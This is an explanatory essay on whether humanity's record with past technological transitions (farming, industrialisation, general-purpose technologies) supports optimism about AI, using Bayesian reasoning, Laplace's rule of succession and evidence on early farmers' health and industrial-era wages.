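# Do Past Technological Transitions Justify Expecting Future Ones? What Can Be Inferred From a Few Historical Cases

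## What is the argument from past transitions?

The argument from past transitions is that humanity came through earlier technological transitions, so it will come through the next one as well. A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to alter how most people in a society live and produce, such as the move to farming or to industry. People have applied the argument to jobs and to artificial intelligence (AI), among other things. Whether it works depends on how much we can infer about a new transition from a handful of past cases.

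Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave a short version of the argument in his July 2023 blog post *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He wrote that major innovations had brought new threats before and that people had brought those threats under control ("We've done it before"). He called this record "the best reason to believe that we can manage the risks". His main example was the car. Crashes began soon after the first cars took to the road, and societies responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws instead of a ban. He wrote that personal computers and the internet also caused turbulence, but that people came out "better off in the end".

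Gates's claim in the post is weaker than its slogan. He wrote that history shows it is "possible" to solve the problems new technologies create, which is much weaker than saying that success is likely. He also covered only risks that were already present or close at hand, and set aside a future AI able to learn any subject or task. Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, pointed out that Gates had signed a public statement the same year listing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

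David Moschella made a more general case in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, published in September 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The argument starts from general-purpose technologies, which many industries use and which serve as a platform for wider social change. Moschella counts "a half dozen or so" in modern times, including electricity, fossil fuels, motorised transport, telecommunications and computing. They brought pollution, traffic and climate change, but Moschella judges their overall effect overwhelmingly positive. The paper places AI in the same series, arguing that its central ideas go back to the 1930s and 1940s and that its recent leap owes more to data, processing power and cheap cloud computing than to any new principle. Moschella therefore expects people to manage AI's risks much as they managed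 those of every important earlier technology, through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements".

Some versions are narrower. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), one author held that technology "has always created more jobs and economic opportunities than it has destroyed", and expected the trend to continue. The reasoning dates back at least to 1830, when the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, in a review of the poet Robert Southey that Econlib reprints, asked why people who see "nothing but improvement behind us" should expect only decline ahead. Macaulay also listed warnings from 1640, 1660, 1783 and other years that taxes or debt would ruin England, and remarked that pessimists had always talked this way, "with just as much apparent reason". His point about pessimists is a separate argument, though it is often made alongside the main one. Repeated false alarms are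 evidence about the people who raise them, and only indirectly about how dangerous transitions are.

### Two claims about the future

History might support either of two forecasts. The recurrence claim is that past transitions show another one will come, and the success claim is that they show people will come through the next one well. Gates and Moschella are mainly interested in the success claim, but the two are easy to confuse because both start from the same list of events.

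They draw on different facts about that list. Whether to expect another transition depends on when the past ones happened, how they were spaced, and whether their causes are still at work, while whether to expect success depends on how the past ones turned out. Similarly, a geologist might use the dates of a volcano's past eruptions to forecast another within the century. The forecast could be excellent and still not show whether the town below will survive, because that would require knowing what happened to the town each time.

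A reason to accept one of the two claims may even be a reason to doubt the other. If transitions recur because technology keeps growing more powerful, that gives us reason to expect another one, but also to expect that it will differ from earlier ones, perhaps in ways that make it harder to handle.

Gates and Moschella combine the claims differently. In 2023 Gates called AI the most transformative innovation that anyone now living would see, and he was optimistic about the outcome. Moschella, in the ITIF essay, is optimistic partly because he expects a modest change and doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity alone. A reader who expects AI to transform society as thoroughly as farming did cannot simply adopt Moschella's optimism, because it depends on that expectation being wrong.

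### The success claim, premise by premise

In conversation the success claim usually takes a single sentence. It needs at least four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. The past transitions were successes.
2. There are enough of them to support a forecast.
3. The next transition is like them in the respects that made them successes.
4. The transitions on record are a fair sample of all the transitions that began.
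5. Therefore, the next transition will probably be a success.

Objections that sound alike in debate often hit different lines of this list, and a good answer to one can leave the others untouched.

Historians who stress the costs of past transitions are disputing premise 1, that the past cases were successes. A transition can enrich distant descendants and ruin the people who live through it, or enrich one society and destroy its neighbour, so whether it counts as a success depends on the standard. Survival of the species is a low standard, much lower than civilisational continuity, which is the unbroken survival of a society's institutions, knowledge and population. Gates judges the outcome "in the end", a late date that favours the optimist. Macaulay, in the review that Econlib reprints, protected the premise with an exception. He knew of no people that had clearly gone backwards except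 through "violent and terrible calamities", such as those that ruined the Roman empire. That exception is so wide that a writer can reclassify almost any failure as a calamity, and history can then no longer contradict the claim of steady improvement.

The complaint that "six cases prove nothing" is aimed at premise 2, the number of cases. One might well see a short run of successes whether the risk of failure was tiny or substantial. Defenders can lengthen the list by including smaller changes, as Gates does with handheld calculators. But each minor invention added makes the list less like a list of great transitions, so the extra cases strengthen premise 2 while weakening premise 3.

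Anyone who says "this time is different" is disputing premise 3, likeness. Moschella opens the ITIF essay by conceding that if AI really is a technology like none before, the good outcomes of the last two hundred years are "much less reassuring", and spends most of the rest defending the likeness. The defence relies heavily on the fact that AI descends from decades of gradual work. That is good evidence about where AI came from, but an invention with old roots can have new effects. The premise requires AI to resemble past technologies in what it does to a society and in how well people can control it. Gates has since come to reject the likeness, writing in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI* (2026) that analogies to past innovations are misleading. Jason Crawford, who writes about progress, has offered a different kind of defence, that humans have a general capacity for solving problems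 which would carry over even to an unfamiliar case.

Someone could grant all of that and still reject premise 4, the fair sample, because of how the known cases came to be known. Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that lasted as typical of all the cases that began. Societies that failed may have left fewer records and fewer descendants to write about them. An observation selection effect goes further. It limits what evidence anyone can see, because observers can exist only under certain conditions. The clearest example is that no one can look back on humanity's extinction.

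### Induction, with bread

The conclusion contains the word "probably" because the argument is inductive. In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion. An inductive argument goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it can have true premises and a false conclusion. For example, Henderson notes in *The Problem of Induction* that bread of a certain appearance has been nourishing so far, which seems to justify expecting the next similar piece to be nourishing too.

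Hardly anyone doubts that the next slice of bread will nourish them, and the four premises explain why. Thousands of earlier slices nourished people, the next one comes from the same sort of flour and oven, and people would have noticed bad slices. Confidence should fall if any of this changes, for instance if the loaf has green spots or if the eater has tried this bakery only twice. Philosophers since David Hume have argued over whether induction has any justification at all, but that problem applies equally to bread and to forecasts about technology, so it is no special reason to distrust the forecasts. It is more useful to ask how much weaker the argument from past transitions is than the argument about bread.

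### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes's theorem puts numbers on such questions. It uses three terms. The prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability after doing so. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The theorem connects them:

posterior = likelihood × prior ÷ overall probability of the evidence

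Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, gives an example with playing cards. A player draws one card from a shuffled deck of fifty-two and lays it face down without looking. Four of the cards in the deck are aces, so the prior probability that this card is an ace is 4/52, or about 7.7%. The player then draws ten more cards, looks at them, and finds no aces.

If the face-down card is an ace, three aces are left among the other 51 cards, and the likelihood, meaning the chance of drawing ten cards without an ace, is about 51.2%. If it is another card, four aces are left and the chance is about 40.5%. Averaging these figures, weighted by the priors of 7.7% and 92.3%, gives the overall probability of the evidence, 41.3%. The posterior is 0.512 × 0.077 ÷ 0.413, or about 9.5%. Counting gives the same answer, because four of the 42 unseen cards are aces, and 4/42 is about 9.5%.

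The probability rose because 51.2% is larger than 40.5%. Ten cards without an ace were about 1.26 times as probable if the hypothesis was true as if it was false, so the odds on an ace rose by that factor, from 1:12 to 1:9.5. If the two figures had been equal, the odds would not have changed.

The two likelihoods become equal if a friend instead looks through the other fifty-one cards and deliberately picks out ten that are not aces. The table looks the same as before, but the friend could have done this whatever the face-down card was. The likelihood is therefore 100% on either hypothesis, and the probability that the face-down card is an ace stays at 7.7%. Premise 4 is about this difference in how the evidence was selected. An advocate who looks for technologies that turned out well will find some whether transitions nearly always go well or only sometimes do, so the resulting list is much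 weaker evidence than an identical list from a survey of every case.

Past successes can also be weak evidence because they were easy. Gates recalls that some mathematics teachers in the 1970s and 1980s feared that calculators would stop students learning arithmetic. A society with no ability to manage dangerous inventions would still have survived the calculator, so surviving it is little evidence of that ability. Avoiding all-out nuclear war, which Gates credits to the non-proliferation regime, was harder. It would be stronger evidence, provided that a less capable society would probably have failed.

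The inference also depends on the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a field researcher who sees one hundred ravens, all black. The basic rules of probability don't determine whether this should raise confidence that the next raven will be black, because that depends on how the researcher's prior linked the ravens to one another. Someone already certain that a coin is fair will still put the chance of heads at 50% after seeing ten heads in a row. Likewise, past transitions can inform a forecast only for someone who thinks they might share something with the next one, such as a common level of risk or a common human ability. Premise 3 asserts that link, and the list of successes alone cannot establish it.

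### Weak evidence and worthless evidence

After ten cards without an ace, the face-down card was more likely to be an ace than before, but it was still very probably not one. Evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without making the hypothesis probable. The entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test. A positive result for a very rare disease raises the probability that the patient has it, though that probability may remain low. In that case, the result also makes it less probable that the patient is healthy, but good health is still more likely than the disease.

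Both sides of the debate about transitions confuse these questions. A critic who shows that six successes do not make a seventh likely has shown that the evidence is weak. To show that it is worthless, the critic would have to argue that the successes were no more probable in a world where transitions usually go well than in one where they often go badly. On the other side, Gates called the record the best reason for confidence, but the best reason available may still be a weak one. An optimist whose confidence comes from something else, such as trust in markets or engineers, can hold a high posterior to which history has contributed almost nothing.

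The same entry makes a point in the argument's favour, which is that varied evidence can support a general hypothesis better than the same amount of similar evidence. For example, finding a gene in tigers and elephants is a stronger reason to think all mammals carry it than finding it in tigers and lions. Farming, factories and electricity have little in common as technologies. If people came through all three transitions well, and by some shared means, that is better evidence of a general ability to cope than if they had come through three generations of office equipment well.

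The objections also differ in how much they can damage the argument. Having too few cases weakens it without defeating it, since even one success from a fair sample is some evidence that success is possible and not extremely rare. Each old case also becomes less relevant the more the new one differs from it. A sample that could never have included failures does the most damage, because every case in it would be a success whatever the true risk was, so adding more cases would provide no further evidence about that risk.

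## How many transitions have there been, and did they succeed?

Forecasting from past transitions requires listing them and recording how each one turned out. Both steps involve choices that historical evidence does not settle. Steam engines, factories and railways can count as three transitions or as parts of one, and an outcome can be a success by one standard and a failure by another. The same twelve thousand years can therefore be counted as two trials with no clear success or as twenty-four trials with no failures.

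### Two, six or twenty-four

The shortest list of transitions has two entries, the shift from foraging to farming and the shift from farming to industrial work. It includes only changes in the basic way most people make a living. The economist Robin Hanson divides history by how fast the world economy grew, and his list is almost as short.

ITIF's half dozen are counted in a smaller unit, the general-purpose technology. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds to the definition that such a technology raises productivity throughout the economy and often brings a new "method of invention". He counts three so far: steam, electricity, and information and communications technology. Carlota Perez, who studies how waves of invention and investment move together, counts five over roughly the same period. These writers mostly agree about what happened but group it differently. For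 instance, ITIF lists telecommunications and computing separately, while Kishtainy combines them.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up a much longer list in *Economic Transformations* (2005). They set four tests for a general-purpose technology. It must be a single, recognisable technology; it must start with much room for improvement and end up in wide use across the economy; it must have many different uses; and it must have many spillover effects, meaning consequences outside the activity it was made for. Twenty-four technologies passed. The first ten are the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron, the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing. The other fourteen date from the late eighteenth century or later and include the steam engine, the railway, electricity, the airplane, the computer and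 biotechnology.

Some entries on the list are small. It includes lean production, a way of running factories that spread from Japan, though few people would say it changed how most people live. It also includes nanotechnology, which belongs to the present century and whose wider effects are still hard to judge.

The tests also favour technologies that turned out well. One of them requires wide use, and people seldom adopt a technology widely unless it is useful to them. Technologies that people tried and abandoned, or that governments banned early, cannot qualify. Nuclear weapons, a standard example of a danger that humanity has lived with and survived, are also missing because no economy uses them for production. (Vernon Ruttan, who studied how military spending affected technology, did include nuclear energy in a list of six.) A count of general-purpose technologies is therefore little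 evidence of how well people handle inventions whose main effect is destructive.

Which past transitions to count depends on the size of the change being forecast. The list of six is reasonable for forecasting a change about as large as the arrival of electricity. For a change as large as farming, there are only two cases of that size, because transitions such as the water wheel and the railway were too small to count.

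### Which cases are independent

The number of cases matters to a forecast only to the extent that they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one would not have settled the outcome of the others. Twenty-four photographs of the same coin toss, for example, provide the result of only one toss.

Many entries on the long list fail this test because they depended on earlier ones. Railways and iron steamships applied the steam engine to transport. The internet needed computers, and computers needed electricity. If industrialisation had failed badly in 1800, most of the later technologies would never have existed, and nobody would count them as further failures. Because a chain like this gains entries only while things go well, a long run of successes is partly a result of how the list grows.

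Farming is the best example of a transition that happened independently in several places. *Uncovering the Holocene roots of contemporary disease-scapes*, a review of how human landscapes shaped disease, dates the earliest farming to about 12,000 years ago in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, and the most recent independent start to about 5,000 years ago in North America. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, add China, where people domesticated millet between about 10,300 and 8,700 years ago, and sub-Saharan Africa, where they domesticated sorghum and other kinds of millet. Farming therefore counts as at least four trials, because these people did not learn it from one another and a failure in one region would not have affected the others.

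Most regions, however, got farming from somewhere else. It reached the Nile Valley about 7,500 years ago as a nearly complete package of Levantine crops and animals, and Europe partly through migrating farmers. These places can show how the same change worked out under different conditions, but they did not invent farming independently.

Industrialisation is at the other extreme, having begun only once, in Britain in the late eighteenth century, and spread from there. Later industrialisers bought British machines, hired British engineers and could see what had gone wrong in British cities. Their experience is still informative, but it shows how well countries cope when they can learn from one that has already been through the transition, which the first country cannot do.

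The world has also become more connected. Early farmers in China and the Levant could succeed or fail independently, but a modern technology can reach every continent within a few years. A transition that happens everywhere at once counts as one trial, no matter how many countries it involves.

### Three standards of success

Every transition on every list succeeded by the lowest standard, which is that the species survived. But as with the calculator, this is weak evidence of human skill, because most of these technologies had no obvious way of killing everyone.

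Civilisational continuity is a higher standard, and whether a transition meets it depends on which society we consider. Stock and colleagues describe the Levant and China, where people domesticated local species over thousands of years, as regions of long-term population continuity. In Britain, however, farmers arrived from the continent and replaced the foragers, a successful expansion for the farmers but the end of the foragers' society. The same thing happened on a larger scale after Europeans developed the three-masted ship, which brought them trade and colonies but brought conquest and epidemics to the peoples of the Americas. Some farming societies also collapsed long after they adopted farming, which makes successes even harder to count.

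In these cases, continuity tended to hold where people developed a technology themselves and had time to adjust, and was more likely to break where the technology arrived with outsiders who already had it. A list with one line per technology hides this difference because it puts the inventors' success and their neighbours' ruin in the same entry.

The strictest standard of success is that the people who lived through the transition were better off. It also matters most to anyone asking how a coming transition will affect people now alive. Good evidence exists for only a few transitions, and the two largest are the best studied.

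### Early farmers' health

Early farmers left no written account of the change, so researchers rely on skeletons. Children who are often ill or underfed tend to grow less, so adult height is a rough measure of childhood health. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011) notes that early explanations of the population boom after farming assumed that farmers were healthier. Studies of the bones pointed instead to more infectious and dental disease and more nutritional deficiencies. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas, though height held steady or rose in some places.

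Farming could have made people less healthy in several ways. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods and depended on a few starchy crops. They lived close together and close to their animals, so infections spread more easily. Irrigating fields and fertilising them with faeces exposed farmers to parasites, and malaria became more common.

But genes also affect height, and farming reached much of Europe with migrants, so shorter skeletons might only mean that the newcomers were genetically shorter. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 167 prehistoric Europeans, 67 women and 100 men, who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago and whose remains included both usable DNA and measurable limb bones. From the DNA they calculated a polygenic score for each person,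 which predicts height from many genetic variants, and they compared this prediction with the height they estimated from the bones.

After adjusting for the height their genes predicted, early farmers were on average 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers who came before them. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. People recovered the lost height slowly. By the same measure, they were taller than the first farmers by 1.95 cm in the Copper Age, 2.70 cm in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm in the Iron Age.

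The result is tentative. Only 23 of the 167 skeletons came from before farming, and the genetic score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues added a broader correction for ancestry, the gap between foragers and farmers shrank to 2.82 cm. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. They think this correction is too strong because it partly counts the same genes twice, but they still advise caution. They also note that an earlier study led by Cox, which used more than a thousand skeletons and a separate set of more than a thousand genomes, found little change in average height between Europe's last foragers and its first farmers.

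Stock and colleagues looked more widely, at 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In most of those regions, people had begun to get smaller before anyone farmed. In the Levant, men's height fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, then held steady for 6,000 years. In China, height changed little until late in the period, while in South Asia it fell throughout. In central and northern Europe, it later rose, at about the time the ability to digest milk in adulthood was spreading. Stock and colleagues conclude that reliance on domesticated plants and animals cannot by itself explain the timing. Farming probably harmed health in many places, but it was not the only cause of smaller bodies, and its effects varied by region.

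Smaller bodies may also be open to more than one interpretation. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, found that the population grew as farming arrived and that women had children at shorter intervals. It explains the smaller bodies by suggesting that energy went into reproduction and fighting disease at the expense of growth. On that account, farming led to more people in somewhat worse health. Whether this was a success may depend on whether one judges by the number of lives or by their average quality.

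The foraging life that farmers gave up was also hard. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* puts life expectancy among foragers at 20 to 40 years, with epidemics and the deaths of mothers and children accounting for up to two thirds of all deaths. But foragers shared these hardships fairly equally, and farming brought steeper social divisions. An average for a farming village can therefore hide how the people at the bottom lived.

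The physical harm lasted for thousands of years. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and described a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or 200 to 240 generations at 25 to 30 years each. Even if farming caused only part of the harm, the time between the people who suffered it and those who eventually benefited was longer than all of written history.

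### Engels' pause

Economists still disagree about who gained from the first decades of industrialisation, even though it left plenty of written records. The dispute centres on the period that Allen (2009) named *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. By the estimates Allen used, output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

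Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and the owners of capital invested part of those profits in more machines and buildings. For several decades there was still too little capital to equip everyone, and most of the gains went to its owners. In Allen's figures, profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the mid-nineteenth. By then investment had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

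Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of British output and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9% and workers' earnings, adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 27.1%. Crafts also rejects the claim that workers' share of national income fell. That share depends on wages relative to the prices of everything Britain produced, and many of those goods, such as cotton cloth for export, were getting cheaper. Measured against those prices, wages rose by 39.8%, almost as fast as output. Workers' share was about 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. Profits took a larger share at the expense of landowners' rents, which Crafts interprets as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich.

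Much of the remaining disagreement is about the wage figures. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by about 38% from 1780 to 1840. Estimates of real earnings growth over the same period are 12% (Charles Feinstein), 18% (Feinstein's wages with Allen's cost-of-living index), 35% (Humphries and Weisdorf) and 46.5% (Gregory Clark). On Clark's figures, earnings grew faster than output per worker, so there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates.

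*Unreal Wages?*, by Humphries and Weisdorf, uses the incomes of men on annual contracts, because most other estimates combine daily wages with a guess at how many days people worked. It concludes that earlier researchers underestimated the working year during the industrial revolution. If so, families earned more than the older estimates suggest, but partly by working more days, and a worker who earns more by giving up rest is not clearly better off.

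ITIF founder Robert Atkinson argues in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) that war debts and bad harvests held incomes down, and that productivity grew so slowly before 1830 that there were few gains for anyone to capture. Crafts's figures support the productivity claim. But the argument mainly defends the factory owners, since a weaver whose pay stood still for thirty years was just as badly off whether the cause was slow growth or greed.

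On that narrower question, Allen's and Crafts's estimates are fairly close. Allen estimates that real wages were flat from 1800 to 1830. Crafts estimates that they rose by about 14% from 1770 to 1830, which is less than a quarter of one per cent a year. The average English worker's real wages had therefore risen very little by 1830, when Macaulay wrote that there was nothing but improvement behind us.

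Crafts gives a reason to judge the period more favorably. Britain's population grew by more than 1% a year between 1770 and 1820, about twice the rate the earlier economy could have sustained without wages falling. Crafts estimates that such rapid population growth would previously have cut real wages by about a quarter. Workers in 1820 were only slightly better off than their grandparents, but perhaps much better off than they would have been without industry. "Better off" can refer to either comparison. The second is more favorable to the period, but it depends on a counterfactual estimate.

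Averages also hide the people who lost most. Handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home, did well at first because machines had made yarn cheap. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Kishtainy describes Manchester weavers surviving on collapsing wages and working eighteen hours a day. Threshing machines also took away the winter earnings of many farm labourers, who rioted between 1830 and 1832.

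These events fall within the two hundred years in which ITIF sees no widespread job losses or social instability. The economy as a whole did keep creating work, as ITIF could reply. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But a clerk's job in 1846 was little help to a weaver who had lost his living in 1825. The harm from early industry fell mainly on two or three generations of workers. That is far fewer than the number of generations of farmers who lived with poorer health, but still long enough to span a whole working life.

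Later technologies have a better record. Kishtainy reports that new kinds of work became more plentiful in the second half of the nineteenth century and in the twentieth, and that wages and living standards rose with them. Computing's record is more doubtful, because real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century even though productivity has grown. There is no comparable evidence on whether the first users of bronze, the wheel or the water wheel benefited.

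### Counts against standards

Any tally of these outcomes is rough, and several entries turn on whose losses count.

| Way of counting | Trials | Species survived | Continuity held | People living through it were better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry, once each | 2 | 2 | 2, or 1 if displaced foragers count | 0 or 1: early farmers probably not, early industrial workers in dispute |
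| Farming by region of independent origin, plus industry | 5 or more | All | At least 3: the Levant, China and industrial Britain | 0 or 1 clear cases: height roughly steady in early farming China and the Levant, industry in dispute |
| ITIF's general-purpose technologies | About 6 | 6 | 6 in Britain and the United States | 6 by ITIF's judgement, 4 without early coal-powered industry and computing |
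| Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's general-purpose technologies | 24 | 24 so far | 24 for the societies that gained, at most 21 if displaced foragers and the peoples of the Americas count | Unknown for most |

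## How much can a few successes prove?

Suppose that the past transitions were successes, that they are a fair sample, and that the next one will be like them. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and each is an equally good guide to the next. Only the number of cases is then in doubt, and we can use probability theory to calculate how strongly a given number of successes supports expecting another. Kishtainy counts three successes, ITIF counts about six, and Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list twenty-four.

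### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the chance of another success after n successes and no failures at (n+1)/(n+2). This formula, called the rule of succession, starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable before any trial.

A simple game shows where the formula comes from. A computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 as the success rate and hides it. For each trial, the computer picks another random number between 0 and 1, and the trial succeeds if the new number is smaller than the hidden one. If the hidden number is 0.7, about 70% of trials succeed.

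Three successes in a row therefore mean the hidden number is the largest of four random numbers. Each of the four is equally likely to be the largest, so this happens in a quarter of games. By the same reasoning, four successes in a row happen in a fifth of games. Among games that start with three successes, the share that continue to a fourth is 1/5 ÷ 1/4, or 4/5. In general, among games that start with n successes, the share that continue to another is (n+1)/(n+2).

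The chance that the next transition succeeds is then 80% after three successes, 87.5% after six and about 96% after twenty-four. But these figures apply only to someone who knows nothing about transitions except how many there were and that all of them succeeded. Laplace's own example, which made the rule notorious, was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that people who ridicule this figure usually leave out Laplace's next remark, that the odds are incomparably higher for anyone who understands what causes the days and seasons. Knowing how something works can be far better evidence than a long run of repetitions, and it can lower the estimated chance of success as well as raise it.

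The uniform prior can also be disputed. Before any trial, n is zero and the rule gives a chance of 1/2, so a person who knows nothing about an event must consider it as likely to happen as not. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should therefore give every Arabic statement an even chance of being true. Zabell considers this appeal to ignorance the rule's weakest point.

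The main alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to success rates near 0% and 100% than to those in the middle. Its appeal is that it leads to the same conclusions whether one describes success by its probability or its odds. With this prior, the chance of another success after n successes and no failures is (n+½)/(n+1).

Both formulas add imaginary cases to the real ones and then calculate the ordinary success rate. Laplace's formula adds one success and one failure, while the Jeffreys prior adds half a success and half a failure. Adding two imaginary cases can change the rate a lot when there are only three real cases, but changes it very little when there are three thousand.

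| Successes without a failure | Chance the next succeeds, uniform prior | Chance the next succeeds, Jeffreys prior | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 87.5% | 63% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 93% | 39% |
| 24 | 96% | 98% | 12% |

After three successes, switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior raises the forecast as much as three more successes would. Neither prior is derived from the historical cases, so a forecast based on so few of them depends largely on which prior the forecaster chose before looking at them.

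With more successes, the two forecasts get closer in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates of the chance of failure grows. After three successes, the uniform prior gives a 20% chance of failure and the Jeffreys prior 12.5%, so one estimate is 1.6 times the other. After twenty-four, they give 3.8% and 2%, which are only about two percentage points apart, but the ratio is 1.9. People with different priors can therefore agree that success is very likely and still disagree by nearly a factor of two about the risk of failure.

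### What a clean record rules out

The last column of the table needs no prior. To calculate it, one takes a possible failure rate, works out how often it would produce a record as clean as the real one, and rejects that rate if the answer is below 5%. If the failure rate is 63%, each transition has a 37% chance of success, and three in a row succeed about 5% of the time. After three successes, the test therefore rejects failure rates above 63% but not lower ones, including some at which more than half of all transitions fail.

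Surgeons have the same problem with a new operation that has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they use a shortcut the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients is harmed, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3 divided by n. The shortcut works well for large numbers. For 24 cases it gives 12.5%, close to the exact figure of 11.7%. For three cases it gives 100%, so it does not exclude any level of risk.

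Getting the upper limit on the failure rate below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, according to Process Excellence Network, a trade site describing tests of manufactured parts. A factory might test that many parts in a day. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 technologies, so reaching 299 would take another 275. Even at the pace since the late eighteenth century, the fastest on their list, those would take more than four thousand years to arrive.

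Likelihoods show more precisely which success rates we can tell apart from a short record. If transitions succeed 90% of the time, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| True success rate | Chance of 3 straight successes | Chance of 6 | Chance of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | Less than one in ten million |
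| 90% | 73% | 53% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98% |

Even three successes can justify a substantial change in confidence. Three successes in three attempts are about 5.8 times as probable at a 90% success rate as at a 50% rate. Someone who started out thinking these two rates equally likely, and no others possible, should go from 50% to about 85% confidence in the higher one.

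The same three successes favour a 99% success rate over a 90% rate by only 1.3 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in the 99% rate from 50% to 57%. Three successes in a row are likely at either rate, so they do little to distinguish the two. Twenty-four successes would favour 99% over 90% by almost 10 to 1, but 99.9% over 99% by only about 1.2 to 1.

A short clean record can therefore rule out a very low success rate but cannot distinguish a small risk from a serious one. If failure means the collapse of a civilisation, a 10% risk per transition is alarming enough to justify pessimism. Yet a world with that risk would still come through six transitions unharmed more often than not, leaving it with the same record we would expect if the risk were one in a thousand.

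### Ten more in a row

Lasting civilisational continuity is less likely than the 80% chance that the next transition succeeds, because the transitions after it would have to succeed too. Suppose there are ten more to come. Each success would be new evidence that the success rate is high, so the chance of the next one would rise from 4/5 to 5/6, then to 6/7, and eventually to 13/14. When these ten fractions are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves 4/14, or about 29%. Multiplying 80% by itself ten times gives only about 11%, which is too low because it ignores the new evidence.

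After six successes, the chance of ten more is 7/17, about 41%, and after twenty-four it is 25/35, about 71%. The choice of prior matters more here than for a single forecast. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of ten more successes after the first three is about 50%, compared with 29% under Laplace's.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the general formula. After n successes in a row, the chance that the next z trials all succeed is (n+1)/(n+z+1). However long the record, this chance shrinks towards zero as z increases. Someone who uses Laplace's rule can therefore become very confident about the next transition but can never come to believe that transitions always succeed. The rule's uniform prior spreads probability evenly over infinitely many success rates, so a rate of exactly 100% has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of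 evidence can raise.

The difficulty is smaller if the series eventually ends. Zabell describes how the philosopher C. D. Broad repeated Laplace's calculation in 1918 for a limited number of cases. If there are only thirteen transitions in all, and the first three went well, the chance that all thirteen go well is 4/14, the same as before, which is far from zero but still low.

Many people found Laplace's result hard to accept because they were confident of some general laws. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, calculated that if a hundred cases have all turned out the same way and a thousand remain, the odds are about ten to one against all the rest doing so. He admitted that this conflicts with how people think, but explained that the calculated probability of all the rest matching is a minimum, which other knowledge can raise. People already have strong evidence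 that nature follows regular laws, so they may generalise from a few instances of something new.

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane put this idea into a formula in 1932. He gave "always succeeds" some prior probability and applied the uniform prior only to the rest. Giving "always" half the prior makes a large difference. After three successes, the probability that every transition will succeed is 80%. The next transition has a 96% chance of succeeding, and the chance of ten more successes in a row is 86%. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard such predictions as closer to common sense than Laplace's.

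Haldane's approach makes sense where a law might hold without exception. Computers have checked every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found that each is the sum of two prime numbers. A mathematical fact could guarantee this pattern, so it would be unreasonable to rule out in advance that it always holds.

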